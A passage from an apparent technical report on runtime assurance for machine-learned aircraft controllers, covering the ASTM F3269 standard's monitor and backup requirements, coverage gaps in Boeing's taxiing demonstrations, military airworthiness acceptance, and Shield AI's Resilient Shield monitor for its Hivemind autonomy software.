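Like Hook and colleagues' proposal for autopilots, the standard requires the trusted parts to meet the assurance level that the complex function would otherwise have needed. The backup may perform worse than the complex function, but it must work safely wherever that function operates.

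This requirement is a serious obstacle for learned monitors. Vanderbilt's autoencoder, SGT's decision trees and the recovery controller in ADAM DMS were all trained on data. If one of them were the only protection for a level A function, its developer would have to assure it to level A, which is the problem runtime assurance was supposed to avoid. Collins's taxiing design fits the standard better because its protection against leaving the runway doesn't depend on a learned monitor.

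The standard also requires coverage. For every condition in which the complex function will operate, there must be a monitor that can detect its misbehavior and a backup that can keep the vehicle safe. Developers have to fill any gap with a new monitor or backup, or else forbid operation there. Applied to Boeing's two demonstrations, the rule gives results like these:

| Condition | Suitable monitor? | Suitable backup? | Network may operate? |
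|---|---|---|---|
| Taxiing with GPS and a visible centerline | Yes | Yes, braking | Yes |
| Taxiing for several minutes without GPS or a visible line | No, the position estimate drifts | Yes, braking | No |
| Flying near an aircraft that broadcasts its position | Yes | Yes, while a safe alternative route exists | Yes, while that route exists |
| Flying near an aircraft that doesn't broadcast | No | No, the backup can't locate the aircraft | No |

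A military aircraft is likely to encounter both prohibited conditions in wartime. Civil operators can often avoid gaps in coverage by staying out of such conditions, but military operators would more often need additional sensors to close those gaps.

According to Nagarajan and colleagues, the drafters who revised the 2017 edition wanted more advice on designing monitors, more worked examples, and a comparison with other architectures. They also wanted requirements that specify the result and leave the design to the manufacturer. The most important addition for military aircraft is probably an arrangement with several monitors. Each may recommend a different backup, but together they must send the switch a single, unambiguous choice.

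The designer must decide in advance which monitor takes priority if a terrain monitor recommends climbing while a traffic monitor recommends descending, as NASA did for its small unmanned aircraft. The standard doesn't prescribe how to set that priority, and Nagarajan and colleagues still list choosing among several monitors and backups as a problem for further research.

Cofer describes a separate effort by two industry standards bodies, SAE and EUROCAE, to set requirements for the trained network itself. Their draft would require representative training data and evidence of how the network handles new or slightly altered inputs. As of 2023, Cofer didn't expect complex networks to meet such requirements yet, so a trusted monitor was the more practical option for a critical function that relies on camera images.

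### Would a military authority accept the evidence?

The Air Force has some connection to F3269. Nagarajan and colleagues thank two Air Force Research Laboratory researchers, and the draft uses Auto GCAS as an example in an appendix. But F3269 is an industry standard written with civil regulators in mind. The US armed services approve their own aircraft, so they don't have to accept a method just because a civil regulator does.

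Showing that an aircraft's design follows F3269 is also only part of a safety argument. Following the standard can help organize the evidence, but the developer would still have to show that the monitor detects danger in time, that its sensors work in the intended conditions, and that the backup is available when needed. For a military aircraft, the evidence should cover jamming, battle damage and an enemy who knows how the monitor works.

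The strongest proof that the military accepts runtime monitors would be an approval for a learned controller to fly without a safety pilot because a monitor limits what the controller can do. Neither Auto GCAS nor the X-62A sets that precedent, because Auto GCAS protects human pilots and the X-62A carries a safety pilot. F3269 doesn't settle whether military airworthiness or test guidance allows such an approval on the basis of a monitor.

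### Boeing's later taxiing tests

Boeing returned to automated taxiing in a project with the European Union Aviation Safety Agency. According to Warwick, the aim was to establish regulatory requirements for safety-related AI, and the demonstrations also included a runway safety system. The caption to Warwick's photograph dates the taxiing demonstration at NASA Ames to "May" but doesn't give the year.

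The company, the task and the type of aircraft are the same as in the DARPA work, so Boeing probably drew on that experience. But these similarities don't establish that the later aircraft used TaxiNet or the Collins monitor. The project also concerned civil regulation, so even software derived directly from the DARPA work would be an example of civil rather than military use.

### Shield AI's monitor for military autonomy software

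Shield AI sells Hivemind, software that flies uncrewed aircraft on missions. The company is developing Resilient Shield, a monitor that sits between Hivemind and the flight control software and intervenes if a command could cause a collision with the ground or another aircraft (Logan, 2025). Logan is a senior director of engineering at Shield AI, and all figures and results here come from the company.

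The project began in fall 2024 and reported three sets of flights in 2025:

| Month | Aircraft | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| June | Cessna 170 | The system issued "Pull Up" alerts for simulated terrain |
| August | Believer, a remote-control aircraft | The system intervened when Hivemind flew toward simulated terrain |
| November | Bearhawk 5 | The system handled four types of encounter with other aircraft, and one combination of traffic and terrain |

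The August flights are the most relevant because the monitor had to override autonomy software, whereas in June it only issued alerts. The combined case in November is a useful test of several monitors working together. With traffic on the right and terrain in the way, the aircraft had to turn left and climb, so responding to only one danger might not have been enough.

Logan doesn't report the number of runs, the closest distances, or how often the system intervened unnecessarily. Like Boeing's collision avoidance demonstration, the November flights relied on the positions that other aircraft broadcast. Shield AI planned to work next on aircraft that don't cooperate, which a monitor must handle in combat.

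Any connection to Assured Autonomy appears to be indirect. Logan uses the phrase "assured autonomy" but doesn't mention the DARPA program. Shield AI's partner on the project is Level 5 Autonomy Labs, led by Mark Skoog, who worked on automatic collision avoidance at NASA for decades. NASA's work on Auto GCAS contributed to the 2017 edition of F3269, which Collins used for taxiing, and Shield AI is designing its monitor to comply with the 2021 edition. Resilient Shield and the Collins monitor therefore both draw on NASA's earlier work, and Logan gives no reason to think that one came from the other.

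Shield AI intended the monitor to work on aircraft of many sizes, including the Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft, which are uncrewed aircraft meant to fly alongside crewed fighters. It planned to offer the monitor to Hivemind customers by mid-2026. These are a supplier's plans and don't show that the Air Force has put the monitor on a combat aircraft.

The test aircraft were also much slower than a combat jet. At the same g-force, the radius of a pull-up grows with the square of the speed, so a jet at 250 meters per second needs about 25 times the radius of a light aircraft at 50. The monitor could use the same logic on both, but engineers would need a new model of the escape maneuver, larger safety margins and flight tests on the jet.
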